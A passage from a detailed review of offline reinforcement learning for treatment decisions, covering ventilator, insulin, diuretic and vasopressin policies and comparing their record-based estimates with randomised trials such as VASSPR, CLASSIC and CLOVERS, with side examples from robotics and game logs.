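The training goal also differed from the one in the table. DeepVent used a discount factor of 0.75 per step, so survival at the end of a full 72-hour course was worth less than 0.01 at the start. The doctors' average of 0.502 would be possible with that factor only if most courses lasted about three steps or fewer, so the evaluation probably used a different factor. During training, early decisions in long courses would have depended mainly on the step-by-step reward, where there was one. As printed, the formula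 for that reward gives a positive value when the APACHE II score rises, meaning the patient is getting sicker. This may be a misprint, since the stated aim was to reward improvement.

The study's better evidence concerns what conservative learning prevents. The double Q-network often recommended tidal volumes above 15 mL/kg, which doctors rarely used and which can injure the lungs. DeepVent mostly stayed between 5 and 7.5, including for patients with extreme measurements. On the other two settings, however, it differed from VentAI:

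| Setting | VentAI | DeepVent |
|---|---|---|
| Tidal volume | 5–7.5 mL/kg three times as often as doctors | Mostly 5–7.5 mL/kg |
| PEEP | Lowest level (0–5 cmH<sub>2</sub>O) 27% less often than doctors | Mostly the lowest level |
| Oxygen | Above 55% much less often than doctors (60% fewer) | Often above 55%, as doctors did |

Both systems learned from the same hospital's records, and both studies reported a large gain over its doctors. The systems agree on tidal volume, for which clinical trials had already provided guidance. A doctor cannot use the estimated values to choose between the systems where they disagree.

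A more recent policy combines conservative Q-learning with a transformer, a network that takes in the patient's earlier measurements. *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests it on "digital twins", which are simulated patients. The test can measure how the twins respond to the policy's choices, but the result depends on whether they respond to unusual ventilator settings as real lungs would.

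### VentPilot and its ventilator-free days

VentPilot, published in the *Journal of Intensive Care* in October 2026, learns ventilator settings from records and takes account of intensive care doctors' preferences. Nonalgorithmic's *VentPilot’s ventilator-free days were an association. What would make them a benefit?* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, whose group works on similar methods, describes the study. The study included 4,296 adults: 3,002 for development and, for validation, 283 at Seoul National University Hospital and 1,011 at the Mayo Clinic in the United States.

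Patients whose care more closely matched VentPilot's recommendations had more ventilator-free days (days alive and off the ventilator), with a difference of 5.0 days in Seoul and 3.1 at the Mayo Clinic. Clinicians had treated these patients without using VentPilot's recommendations. The study used a weighted form of concordance analysis, so the difference may come from the patients themselves rather than their care.

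Suppose ventilator settings have no effect on how many ventilator-free days patients have. Half the patients have lungs that are easy to manage and average 22 days, while the other half average 12. Doctors' choices resemble the system's advice for 75% of the easy patients and 25% of the difficult ones. Patients whose treatment resembled the advice then average 19.5 days and the others 14.5, so the system appears to add 5.0 days although its advice has no effect. Weighting would remove the difference if the record showed which patients were difficult, but a doctor may have recognised them from something nobody wrote down.

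VentPilot also scored higher than the doctors in fitted Q-evaluation. That estimate uses the study's own reward scale, is separate from the extra days, and does not show that treatment caused them. The most demanding test was a retrospective one at the Mayo Clinic, and the VentPilot team calls for further clinical evaluation.

Ventilator-free days are easy to measure in a randomised trial. The Bottom Line's *ACTiVE* describes one from 2025 that tested INTELLiVENT-ASV, a commercial system that adjusts the ventilator automatically but did not learn its rules from hospital records. The system did not increase ventilator-free days by day 28 compared with conventional ventilation under a protocol. The trial did not test VentPilot's advice, but its result makes it harder to believe, without a trial, that better settings would add three to five days.

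### A ventilator policy running silently

*Intelligent Lung Support in the Intensive Care Unit (IntelliLung)*, by Theilen, Huhle and colleagues (2026), describes a planned study of a ventilator system in 530 patients across several European countries. The software will make recommendations from live patient data, but the doctors will not see them. Its conservative Q-learning model learned from 10,057 stays in MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID, a Swiss intensive care collection.

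*Advancing Safe Mechanical Ventilation Using Offline RL with Hybrid Actions* (Yousuf, Li and colleagues, 2026), a related paper from the project, extends the method to six ventilator settings. The algorithm chooses some settings on a continuous scale instead of from a few levels. Its reward combines ventilator-free days with physiological targets.

The main measure in the 530-patient study is the share of time that doctors' settings fall within IntelliLung's recommended ranges. The study can show whether the software handles missing or late data and whether its advice looks sensible in current patients. It cannot show whether the software benefits patients, because software that always agrees with doctors adds nothing, and the study cannot show who was right when they disagree. Theilen and colleagues plan to use the results to prepare trials in which doctors do see the advice.

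### RL-DITR and insulin

RL-DITR, a system that recommends insulin doses, guided patients' treatment. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*. They developed it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, covering 119,941 days of treatment. To recommend doses, it divides each day into seven periods, before and after each meal and at bedtime.

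It combines a patient model, which predicts how glucose will respond to a dose, with a policy model trained on those predictions. Training also rewards the policy for imitating doctors, which keeps its doses within the range doctors usually prescribe. For patients held back from training, its doses differed from the doctors' by an average of 1.1 units. The patient model's glucose predictions had an average error of 2.1 mmol/L. The target range is 3.9 to 10.0, so when the model predicts 6.0, an error of that size could mean the actual reading is at the bottom of the range.

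Wang and colleagues then tested the system in stages. For 40 past patients, they compared its doses and those of 15 doctors with the choices of an expert panel:

| Source of the dose | Average difference from the panel |
|---|---|
| Junior doctors | 1.46 units |
| Intermediate doctors | 1.27 units |
| RL-DITR | 1.18 units |
| Senior doctors | 0.95 units |

At another hospital, experts who did not know the source of each plan preferred RL-DITR's plans to those of the treating doctors about 65% of the time. These reviews test whether experts like the doses, not how patients respond to them. The team then connected the system to live hospital records for 20 patients. By the second review, specialists at the bedside were adopting 77.5% of its plans.

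Sixteen patients received five days of insulin treatment guided by the system. Doctors reviewed the advice and followed 90.2% of it. Average glucose fell from 11.1 mmol/L in the first 24 hours to 8.6 in the last 24, which met the trial's main goal. The share of time in the target range rose from 61.4% to 85.5%, and time below it barely changed, from 1.2% to 1.3%. No patient had severe low blood sugar.

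The trial had no control group. Its patients had entered hospital to bring their glucose under control, and ordinary care there includes regular meals, frequent tests and dose changes. Their glucose would probably have fallen without RL-DITR, so the drop of 2.5 mmol/L doesn't measure the system's effect. The trial's small size also limits the safety result. Even if a complication affected one patient in six, a group of 16 would have no cases about 5% of the time. The trial does show that doctors were willing to follow a policy learned from records and could do so for five days without obvious harm. Wang and colleagues call for a larger randomised trial at several hospitals.

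### A daily decision about diuretics

Loop diuretics make the kidneys pass more salt and water, which helps clear fluid from the lungs. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, studied 36,570 admissions of patients who needed extra oxygen at a Michigan hospital. The only decision each day, for up to eight days, was whether to give a loop diuretic. The team trained the policy on admissions from 2015 to 2018 and tested it on 6,805 from 2019.

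The study grouped 243 features of each patient's condition into 60 states and used a batch-constrained method that also penalised uncertain choices. The reward was for leaving hospital alive. The most useful addition was to leave the decision to doctors in the 36 states where the choice made little difference to the estimated outcome. In another 22, the policy recommended what most doctors already did. In the last two, it always recommended the drug, although doctors gave it only about a third of the time.

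| Test patients | Admissions | Effective sample size | Mortality under doctors | Estimated mortality under the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 6,805 | 3,168 | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Passed through either of the two states | 2,152 | 550 | 3.8% | 2.2% |

The effective sample sizes are far larger than the few dozen common in sepsis studies. The choice is yes-or-no, the sequence is short and the policy often defers, all of which make it easier to find patients whose care matched the policy. When the team removed the deferral step, no policy's effective sample size reached 10% of the validation data.

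The gain for all patients is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 0.03 percentage point rise in mortality to a 1.05 point fall. For patients who passed through the two states, the interval is a fall of 0.38 to 2.75 points. The estimates imply about 35 fewer deaths among all the test patients and about 34 in this smaller group, so nearly all the estimated benefit comes from one piece of advice.

Patients in the two states were older than average and had signs of mild kidney impairment, which may explain why doctors held back. Lee, Tang and colleagues argue that these patients could still benefit because they had high levels of BNP, a blood marker that rises when excess fluid strains the heart. Average BNP was 540 in one state but only 406 in the other, compared with 397 in the whole population, so the argument fits only the first state.

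Hidden differences between patients could also produce the result. If doctors withheld the drug from people who looked dehydrated or too frail for it, the treated third would have survived more often even if the drug did nothing. A large effective sample size does not protect against this. The strongest test so far used later patients at the same hospital, and the team regards it as a preliminary step before a prospective study.

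### Whether a fast outcome makes learning easier

| System | Decision | Outcome | Strongest test reported in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| VentAI | 343 combinations every four hours | Survival | Records from other hospitals |
| DeepVent | 343 combinations every four hours | Survival | Records from the same hospital |
| VentPilot | Ventilator settings | Ventilator-free days | Records from another hospital |
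| Diuretic policy | Yes or no each day | Survival | Later records from the same hospital |
| RL-DITR | Insulin doses through the day | Blood glucose | 16 patients, no control group |

An algorithm can learn much more from blood glucose than from deaths. The insulin records divide each day into seven periods, so they could hold up to 840,000 glucose readings, many taken within hours of a dose. The diuretic records cover nearly three times as many admissions but contain only 1,978 deaths, each of which may follow several days of decisions.

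Confounding is also less of a problem with insulin, because doctors choose doses largely from glucose readings that are in the record. An algorithm can therefore compare patients who had similar readings but received different doses. The record will still omit some reasons for a dose, such as that the patient has stopped eating, but a doctor's unrecorded impression probably matters less here than in septic shock.

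Insulin predictions are also easier to check, because developers can compare yesterday's prediction with today's reading. Staff can then correct a dose that is too high. These comparisons only test predictions for doses that doctors are willing to give. For riskier experiments, researchers can use simulated patients, as Frost and colleagues did. *An Insulin Bolus Advisor for Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses a simulator, accepted by regulators, that models meals, insulin absorption, glucose sensors and pumps. The simulator covers type 1 diabetes, so it could not replace a trial of RL-DITR, but sepsis researchers have no simulator with similar regulatory acceptance.

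The largest difference is in the size of a randomised trial. These are approximate numbers for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the usual 5% significance level:

| Effect to detect | Patients in each group |
|---|---|
| Glucose lower by 1 mmol/L, if it varies between patients as at the end of the RL-DITR trial | 90 |
| Mortality of 2.2% instead of 3.8% | 1,800 |
| Mortality of 5.7% instead of 6.2% | 35,000 |

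A single hospital could run the first trial. The second, which would test the diuretic advice only in the patients it affects, would need several hospitals but is feasible. The third would be larger than almost any trial in hospital medicine. So a policy that defers to doctors in most states is safer, and it is also easier to test because it shows which patients to enrol.

An outcome that can be measured quickly is useful only if improving it also helps the patient. Blood oxygen responds to ventilator settings within minutes, but settings that improve it today can injure the lungs over the following days. Kondrup and colleagues left the oxygen setting out of their step-by-step reward because rewarding a normal value could discourage doctors' justified use of extra oxygen. Glucose is a safer target over five days because very high and very low readings are both dangerous in themselves. But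 the RL-DITR trial was far too short and small to show whether its patients had fewer complications or lived longer.

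## Advice on vasopressin and fluids compared with randomised trials

Vasopressin offers the closest comparison so far between a treatment rule learned from records and a randomised trial. In March 2025, a reinforcement learning study called OVISS concluded that doctors should start the drug earlier and give it to far more patients with septic shock. In October 2026, investigators reported a trial of 3,959 adults in which earlier vasopressin did not improve survival. The trial compared two fixed dose thresholds and did not test the learned rule, so its result does not settle whether the rule works.

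Doctors usually add vasopressin, a hormone, when norepinephrine alone does not raise blood pressure enough, but they disagree about how long to wait. *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* gives the usual guideline range for adding it as a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute.

There was already some evidence that starting vasopressin earlier might be better. VASST, a 2008 trial of 778 patients, found no overall difference in 28-day mortality when doctors added vasopressin to norepinephrine. But according to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, mortality among patients with milder shock was 26.5% with vasopressin and 35.7% without it (p = 0.05). Milder shock meant needing less than 15 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute, or about 0.2 micrograms per kilogram per minute for someone weighing 70 kg. This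 borderline result in one subgroup is weak evidence, but it gave researchers a specific idea to test.

### How OVISS learned its rule

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) used the records of 3,608 patients already receiving norepinephrine at five hospitals of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). The team divided each stay into one-hour steps, from an hour after shock started until the patient recovered, left intensive care or reached 120 hours. The only decision at each step was whether to start vasopressin.

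This problem is much simpler than choosing among the AI Clinician's 25 dose combinations. The state included fixed characteristics, such as age and other illnesses, and 14 measurements that changed over time. The team averaged repeated measurements within each hour and filled in missing values with the last recorded one.

The reward combined death in hospital with changes in lactate, blood pressure, SOFA score and norepinephrine dose. In *ABC’S of AI*, a critique of the study, Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) give two of the weights, −20 for death and +1 for a fall in the norepinephrine dose, and warn that many small rewards could add up to more than the penalty for death. With the discount factor of 0.99 per hour, a death at hour 120 lowers the value of the first decision by only about 6 points (20 × 0.99<sup>119</sup>). Six early falls in the norepinephrine dose would roughly cancel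 that penalty.

Rewarding a lower norepinephrine dose also directly favours vasopressin. Both drugs raise blood pressure, so a nurse can usually reduce norepinephrine after starting vasopressin. The algorithm receives a reward for this substitution whether or not it improves the patient's chance of survival.

### What the rule recommended

The team tested the rule on 10,217 patients from three other sources: MIMIC-IV, eICU and 18 hospitals of the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center (UPMC).

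| | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients started on vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose at the start (micrograms/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Median SOFA score at the start | 9 | 7 |
| Median lactate at the start | 3.6 mmol/L | 2.5 mmol/L |

The rule differs from the doctors mainly in how many patients would receive vasopressin. Its median start is only an hour earlier than theirs, and in MIMIC-IV it was an hour later.

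Its advice to start vasopressin at a low norepinephrine dose may partly reflect practice at the hospitals whose records it was trained on. Doctors at UCSF typically started vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.14, compared with 0.6 at UPMC. A rule that copied UCSF's timing would also have started vasopressin earlier than UPMC's doctors did.

Some of these patients may not have had septic shock. The Sepsis-3 definition requires a lactate above 2 mmol/L, but the median at the start of shock was 1.8 or 1.9 in the UCSF, MIMIC-IV and eICU patients, so at least half of them were below the limit on the measurement used. Murray and colleagues also doubt that MIMIC-IV and eICU can identify septic shock reliably by these criteria.

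### The estimated benefit

The rule's value, estimated by weighted importance sampling, was 31 points higher than the doctors' (95% interval 15 to 52), with 29 points of the gain attributed to mortality. But if each death subtracted 20 points, even a policy that saved everyone could add only about 8 points to the average, because 41% of the external patients died. The published figure must be on a different scale and cannot be converted directly into lives saved.

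Few patients received exactly the care the rule recommended. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the recommended hour. About 6,500 others never received the drug although the rule recommended it. If the calculation required a match in every hour, at most about 1,700 of the 10,217 patients could have had any weight in the result, and for most of those the rule never recommended vasopressin.

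The study's best-known result comes from a concordance analysis. The team marked whether the doctor's decision each hour matched the rule, then weighted the data to make matched and unmatched hours comparable on recorded measurements. The odds ratio for death in hospital was 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) for care that matched the rule compared with care that did not.

A match could mean that the doctor started vasopressin when the rule advised it, or withheld it when the rule did not. The odds ratio therefore does not directly estimate the effect of starting earlier. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care doctor Natalie Achamallah says OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

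The same analysis linked care that matched the advice to less than half the odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis (odds ratio 0.47). Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that vasopressin may improve filtration in the kidneys. An effect that large should be easy to detect in a randomised trial.

For comparison, the team tested three simple rules: start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when the norepinephrine dose exceeds 0.7, or when blood pressure is still low 12 hours after shock began. All three had worse results than the doctors' decisions. Murray and colleagues note that these rules start the drug later than current practice supports, and suggest thresholds such as a lactate of 2 or a norepinephrine dose of 0.25. Outperforming the three rules therefore does not show that a neural network is needed to start vasopressin earlier.

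A hospital's ordinary protocol can produce a similar association. *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (De Nadal, 2026) studied 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to start vasopressin when norepinephrine reached 0.25, and not before. Mortality was 30.6% when care followed the protocol and 52.6% when it did not. After adjustment, the odds of death were 2.27 times as high without adherence (1.08 to 4.85).

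Under this protocol, many patients would wait longer for vasopressin than OVISS advises, yet following it was also associated with lower mortality. The two findings do not directly contradict each other, because the percentages in de Nadal's study imply that about 38 of the 57 departures from protocol were failures to start the drug at a high norepinephrine dose, and only 19 were early starts. But patients who started early had more new atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, than those whose doctors withheld the drug (47.4% against 13.2%). The groups are too small for either comparison to be a good guide to when to start vasopressin.

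### Checks for confounding

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported an E-value of 1.46, so an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it had a risk ratio of 1.46 with both survival and receiving care that matched the advice. The E-value is only 1.27 for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. The model did not include the source of infection or how soon doctors controlled it, for example by draining an abscess. Murray and colleagues say it also left out antibiotics and other vasopressors. Factors like these could plausibly be strong enough to explain the association.

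The team also ran two tests in which it expected to find no effect. In one, the outcome was whether patients died in an odd- or even-numbered time block. Matching care was not significantly associated with this outcome (odds ratio 1.17, 0.94 to 1.44). However, hidden severity of illness would raise deaths in odd and even blocks alike, so the test could easily miss the bias that matters most here.

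In the other, more informative test, the team examined a policy of starting vasopressin in everyone two hours after shock began, and found no reduction in mortality (odds ratio 1.10, 0.94 to 1.30). The team treated this policy as a false exposure, but a hospital could adopt it. If the analysis can be trusted, giving the drug early to everyone does not help, and any benefit of the OVISS rule must come from choosing the right patients or the right hour.

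Several reasonable changes to the analysis weakened the main result. At UPMC, adding characteristics of the hospital and unit gave an odds ratio of 0.87 (0.75 to 1.01). With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, it was 0.91 (0.79 to 1.11). The association was also no longer significant with two-hour steps or with equal weights for each part of the reward. These analyses do not rule out a benefit, but doctors have no clinical reason to prefer one-hour steps to two-hour steps, so whether a treatment seems to save lives should not depend on that choice.

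Other observational work shows why it is hard to separate the effect of starting vasopressin late from the effect of severe illness. According to SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, patients who started vasopressin at 28 micrograms of norepinephrine per minute had nearly twice the odds of death of those who started at 9. But the time since shock began had no significant association with death after adjustment for severity. The norepinephrine dose reflects how ill a patient is as well as how long the doctor waited. If waiting caused the extra deaths, one would expect the time since shock began to matter too.

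### The VASSPR trial

The Intermountain Health trial avoided this problem by randomising when hospitals recommended vasopressin. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reports that earlier vasopressin improved neither mortality nor other outcomes in the trial, which was published in *JAMA*. Europa Press' *Sepsis* (2026) identifies the trial as VASSPR, the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic trial, which ran in 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho from February 2024 to July 2025.

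*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which each hospital alternated monthly between two strategies for starting vasopressin. The starting strategy was chosen at random. Under the early strategy, nurses started vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reached the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute. Under the late strategy, they waited until it reached 0.4. The vasopressin dose was the same in both.

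In the trial, the advice doctors received depended on the date a patient arrived. Doctors at the same hospital would receive different advice for two equally ill patients if one arrived on 31 May and the other on 1 June. The trial enrolled every adult who received a vasopressor for septic shock. The ethics board waived consent because both strategies were within usual care and doctors could depart from either.

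The hospitals put the assigned threshold into their standard electronic orders, and pop-up alerts prompted doctors who had not ordered vasopressin. The investigators analysed patients by the strategy in force when they enrolled, whatever treatment they later received. This keeps the comparison fair, but it reduces the measured effect if many doctors ignore the advice.

Europa Press reports that survival, time out of hospital and other measures of recovery were similar over 28 days. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood, was slightly more common with early vasopressin. Ithan Peltan, who led the trial, concludes that doctors can safely wait to see whether a patient gets worse before starting vasopressin, which is expensive.

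### How large a benefit the trial could have missed

A trial that finds no significant difference can still be compatible with a useful benefit. This trial was planned for 2,050 patients, which would have given it an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 33.0% to 27.6%, but it enrolled nearly twice as many. With mortality near 33% and about 1,980 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval would extend roughly three percentage points on either side of the observed difference, before allowing for the grouping of patients by hospital and month.

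The odds ratio in OVISS compares matched with unmatched decisions, so it does not directly predict a difference for VASSPR. A rough test is to assume that early vasopressin really did multiply the odds of death by 0.81. The difference in the trial would then depend on how many patients the strategy affected. The protocol expected about 70% of patients to reach a dose of 0.1, and 40% of this group to die under the late strategy.

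| Patients affected by the early strategy | Expected fall in mortality across the trial |
|---|---|
| All of them | 4.5 points |
| Only those who reach 0.1 (about 70%) | 3.5 points |
| Half of those who reach 0.1 | 1.7 points |

If mortality was almost equal in the two groups, the interval would exclude the first figure and probably the second, but not the third. If mortality was two percentage points lower with early vasopressin, the interval would include all three, although the result would still not be significant. The description of survival as "similar" makes almost equal mortality more likely but does not prove it.

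How to interpret the trial therefore depends on how closely doctors followed the assigned strategies. The investigators planned to record how many patients received vasopressin and how high their norepinephrine dose rose before they started it. If those figures differed widely between the groups, the trial is strong evidence against a benefit of the size OVISS suggested. If doctors treated both groups in much the same way, it provides little evidence about when to start the drug, though it would still show that recommending an earlier start achieved little.

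The kidney result is harder to reconcile with OVISS. If 10% of patients need kidney replacement therapy under the late strategy, an odds ratio of 0.47 would lower this to 5%. Even if only half the patients were affected, a trial of this size could easily detect the fall of 2.5 points. VASSPR's main secondary outcome was the number of days alive without such therapy, and Deutsches Ärzteblatt reports no improvement in outcomes other than mortality. That outcome also depends on deaths, so it isn't an exact test of the odds ratio, but halving the need for kidney replacement therapy should have improved it detectably.

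### How far the trial tested the learned rule

The trial's thresholds overlap with the OVISS rule without reproducing it:

| Strategy | Norepinephrine dose when vasopressin starts |
|---|---|
| VASSPR, early | 0.1 |
| OVISS rule | Median 0.20; middle half of patients 0.08 to 0.45 |
| Doctors in the OVISS data | Median 0.37; middle half of patients 0.17 to 0.69 |
| VASSPR, late | 0.4 |

On average, VASSPR's early strategy started vasopressin earlier than the OVISS rule, and its late strategy was close to ordinary practice. But for a quarter of the patients it would treat, the rule started vasopressin at 0.45 or more, which is later than VASSPR's late strategy. Some of these patients may have been on a high dose from the first hour. The rule also used the time since shock began, SOFA score and lactate, so it could advise different treatment for two patients on the same dose.

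Its defenders could therefore argue that early vasopressin helps some patients and harms others, and that only an individual rule can tell them apart. The rule would start vasopressin below 0.45 in about 65% of patients, and later or never in the other 35%. If these earlier starts lowered overall mortality by 4.5 points, a rough calculation shows that early vasopressin would have to raise mortality by about 13 points in the other 35% for a fixed early threshold to have no average effect. The excess of cardiogenic shock shows that some harm is possible, but 13 points would be a very large effect for this drug.

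The calculation leaves out any benefit from choosing the exact hour, and a smaller benefit would require less harm. For example, if the rule saved one patient in a hundred, the harm in the others would need to be only about three points, which VASSPR cannot exclude.

Differences between the patients are a less convincing explanation. VASSPR included milder cases, but its protocol gave an expected mortality of 40% for patients who reached the early threshold, close to the 41% in the external OVISS data. Both studies also included community hospitals. They covered different years, however, and other aspects of care may also have differed.

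Confounding seems the most likely explanation for most of the apparent benefit. The OVISS association was weak enough that modest hidden differences between patients could explain it, and it depended on analysis choices such as the length of a time step. Earlier trials also gave little reason to expect such a large effect. Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio for death of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) for vasopressin and related drugs. If mortality were 40%, a risk ratio of 0.95 would lower it by two percentage points, while an odds ratio of 0.81 would lower it by five.

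Researchers could test the OVISS rule better by applying it to the VASSPR trial's data and identifying the patients it would have treated early. If the rule is right, assignment to early treatment should have lowered mortality in that group and helped less, or caused harm, in the rest. Because the month of arrival determined the assignment, doctors' unrecorded reasons for starting the drug would not bias the comparison. The protocol allows other researchers to request the data after publication. The investigators planned to compare effects by age, kidney disease, heart disease and several other characteristics, but not by a learned rule's advice.

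FindATrial's *Early versus standard timing of vasopressin for adults with septic shock* describes another trial, a Cleveland Clinic pilot with an estimated 300 patients. It uses decision support in the electronic record to randomise each patient to early or usual timing. It does not test the OVISS rule either, but the same software could in principle deliver a learned rule's advice for half the patients.

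### Less fluid and earlier vasopressors

The AI Clinician's general advice was to give less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors did. Three large trials have tested strategies in that direction:

| Trial | Patients | Reduction in fluid | Outcome with less fluid, compared with more |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLASSIC (2022) | 1,554 with septic shock in intensive care | About 2 litres during the intensive care stay | 90-day mortality 42.3% against 42.1% (difference 0.1 points, −4.7 to 4.9) |
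| CLOVERS (2023) | 1,563 with low blood pressure early in sepsis | About 2.1 litres in 24 hours | Death before discharge home by day 90: 14.0% against 14.9% (difference −0.9 points, −4.4 to 2.6) |
| ARISE FLUIDS (2026) | 1,000 with early septic shock in emergency departments | About 1.1 litres in 24 hours | Median of 76 days alive and out of hospital in both groups |

CLASSIC restricted fluid in patients who had already received at least a litre, while CLOVERS and ARISE FLUIDS combined less fluid with earlier vasopressors. All three changed how much fluid patients received, so poor adherence is less likely to explain their lack of benefit than it might be in VASSPR.

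*Arise fluids* (2026), the report of the newest trial, notes that the earlier results were too imprecise to rule out an important benefit or harm. A difference in mortality of three or four percentage points is within the confidence intervals of both CLASSIC and CLOVERS. But the AI Clinician's estimated value implied that following its advice would cut deaths by about half. That would have meant a fall of more than seven points in CLOVERS and about 21 in CLASSIC, both well outside the intervals.

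ARISE FLUIDS provides less information about deaths than its main result suggests, because a median of 76 days can stay almost the same when a few more patients die. In comments published by McMaster Optimal Aging, an intensive care specialist notes that mortality at 28 and 90 days was higher in the early-vasopressor group, although not significantly. Another commenter notes that about 20% more patients in that group needed kidney replacement therapy, also not a significant difference, and argues that early fluid may offer a substantially better chance of survival. The trial supports neither that conclusion nor the opposite one, but neither the mortality result nor the kidney result favours the direction of the AI Clinician's advice.

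These trials did not test the AI Clinician's choices for individual patients. They enrolled people with shock or low blood pressure, whereas the AI Clinician also advised on many patients with milder sepsis. Its developers thought that some people who were not in shock should receive a low-dose vasopressor, which no trial in the table tested. If the AI Clinician's estimated benefit came mainly from giving everyone less fluid and more vasopressor, the trials contradict it. If the benefit came from choosing the right treatment for each patient, the evidence for it is still the 2018 analysis of hospital records.

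## Learning when exploration is forbidden or limited

VASSPR gives a more reliable answer about early vasopressin than OVISS because each patient's strategy depended on the date rather than on a doctor's judgement. An algorithm that is free to explore has this advantage at every decision. It can also try treatments that no doctor in the records gave, and the results soon correct any value it has overestimated.

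Da Costa Cunha and colleagues explain that choosing a treatment independently of the doctor's intuition keeps unrecorded conditions from influencing the choice. An algorithm that chooses treatments does this automatically, because it uses only the recorded state. It must also vary its choices, since always giving the same treatment in the same state would produce no data on the alternatives.

### Robots and game logs

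Offline reinforcement learning has had clearer successes in robotics, partly because researchers can collect exploratory data before learning starts. In *Learning Where it Matters*, Hausdörfer, Schwarz and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm on assembly tasks such as pressing one LEGO brick onto another. The arm repeated a demonstrated movement until it reached the difficult part. From there it took a random action 80% of the time and otherwise moved straight towards the goal. A safety rule pulled it back whenever it strayed too far from the target. In 2.5 hours it made 500 attempts at the LEGO task, and 375 succeeded.

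The team then trained policies on different kinds of data and tested them on the real robot:

| Source of the data | Learning method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Human operator | Offline reinforcement learning | 30% |
| Robot, no random actions | Offline reinforcement learning | 20% |
| Robot, no random actions | Imitation | 84% |
| Robot, 80% random actions | Imitation of successful attempts | 20% |
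| Robot, 80% random actions | Offline reinforcement learning | 94% |

Offline reinforcement learning on data from the robot's own attempts succeeded 94% of the time when the data included random actions and 20% when they did not. In a simulated version, however, policies failed if every action in the data was random, because the robot then seldom completed the task. The comparison with the human operator is harder to interpret, since the team left out the operator's failed attempts. Purposeful data suited imitation better. Hospital records are closer to purposeful data, because doctors try to give good treatment rather than choosing doses at random.

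Robots can also collect more data after the first round of training. In *π*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) first trained a general robot model by offline reinforcement learning on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations. Then they let the robot practise, recorded whether each attempt succeeded, had people correct some of its mistakes, and retrained the model on everything collected so far. On some of the hardest tasks, such as making espresso, this practice more than doubled the robot's output and roughly halved its failures. Each round of training was offline, but the new data came from the latest policy and so included its actual mistakes. A sepsis policy learned from health records gets only the first round, without data from its own decisions.

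Game logs are more like hospital records, because people made the decisions for their own reasons. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers*, trained models to play competitive Pokémon using logs of 475,000 human battles. The logs showed only what a spectator saw, so the researchers had to reconstruct what each player knew, guessing unseen parts of the players' teams from usage statistics. They point out that patient records need a similar conversion, and that the reconstructed problem may differ from the real one.

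The data held 38 million decisions, about 190 times as many as the AI Clinician's training set. The best policy trained only on human games was roughly an average player, with a 41–58% chance of beating a random opponent, depending on the version of the game. After the team added games that its agents had played against each other, the chance rose to 64–80%, and the best agents reached the top 10% of active players. In StarCraft II, *AlphaStar Unplugged* (2023) reports that agents trained only on human games won 90% of matches against an earlier agent that imitated people. Offline learning can therefore beat imitation without new data, but in both games researchers could measure the improvement by having the agents play.

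Known action probabilities do not explain these successes, because Hausdörfer's algorithm never used them and Grigsby's team did not know how its human players chose their moves. The game logs were also incomplete. Two other differences from medicine seem to matter more. A failed test takes a robot a few seconds or loses a player one game, so researchers can discard bad policies quickly. The robot's actions also largely decide whether two bricks fit together, so a few dozen attempts are enough to reveal the difference between success rates of 30% and 94%. Most sepsis patients would probably live, or die, on any dose that doctors consider reasonable, so the choice of dose has a much smaller effect, which unrecorded differences in severity can more easily obscure.

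### Treatments to avoid

Records that cannot identify the best treatment may still show which ones tend to end badly. Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, call a state a dead end if the patient will die whatever doctors do next. They train a Q-function, $Q_D$, with no discounting and a reward of −1 for death and 0 for everything else. Then $-Q_D(s,a)$ is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment $a$, assuming the best possible care from then on. A policy satisfies their safety condition if

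$$\pi(a \mid s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

If at least 80% of patients would die after a treatment even with the best later care, the policy may choose that treatment at most 20% of the time. A second Q-function, trained with a reward of 1 for recovery, serves as a check. This method can warn against one treatment without ranking all 25.

The team applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III and tested it on 2,942 of them. Among patients who died, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It also identified 2.7% of the patients who died as already in a dead end 48 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.2%. Even that low rate matters because the test set had 2,660 survivors and only 282 deaths. If the percentages apply to all of them, the method labelled about eight patients who died and five who survived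 as beyond saving.

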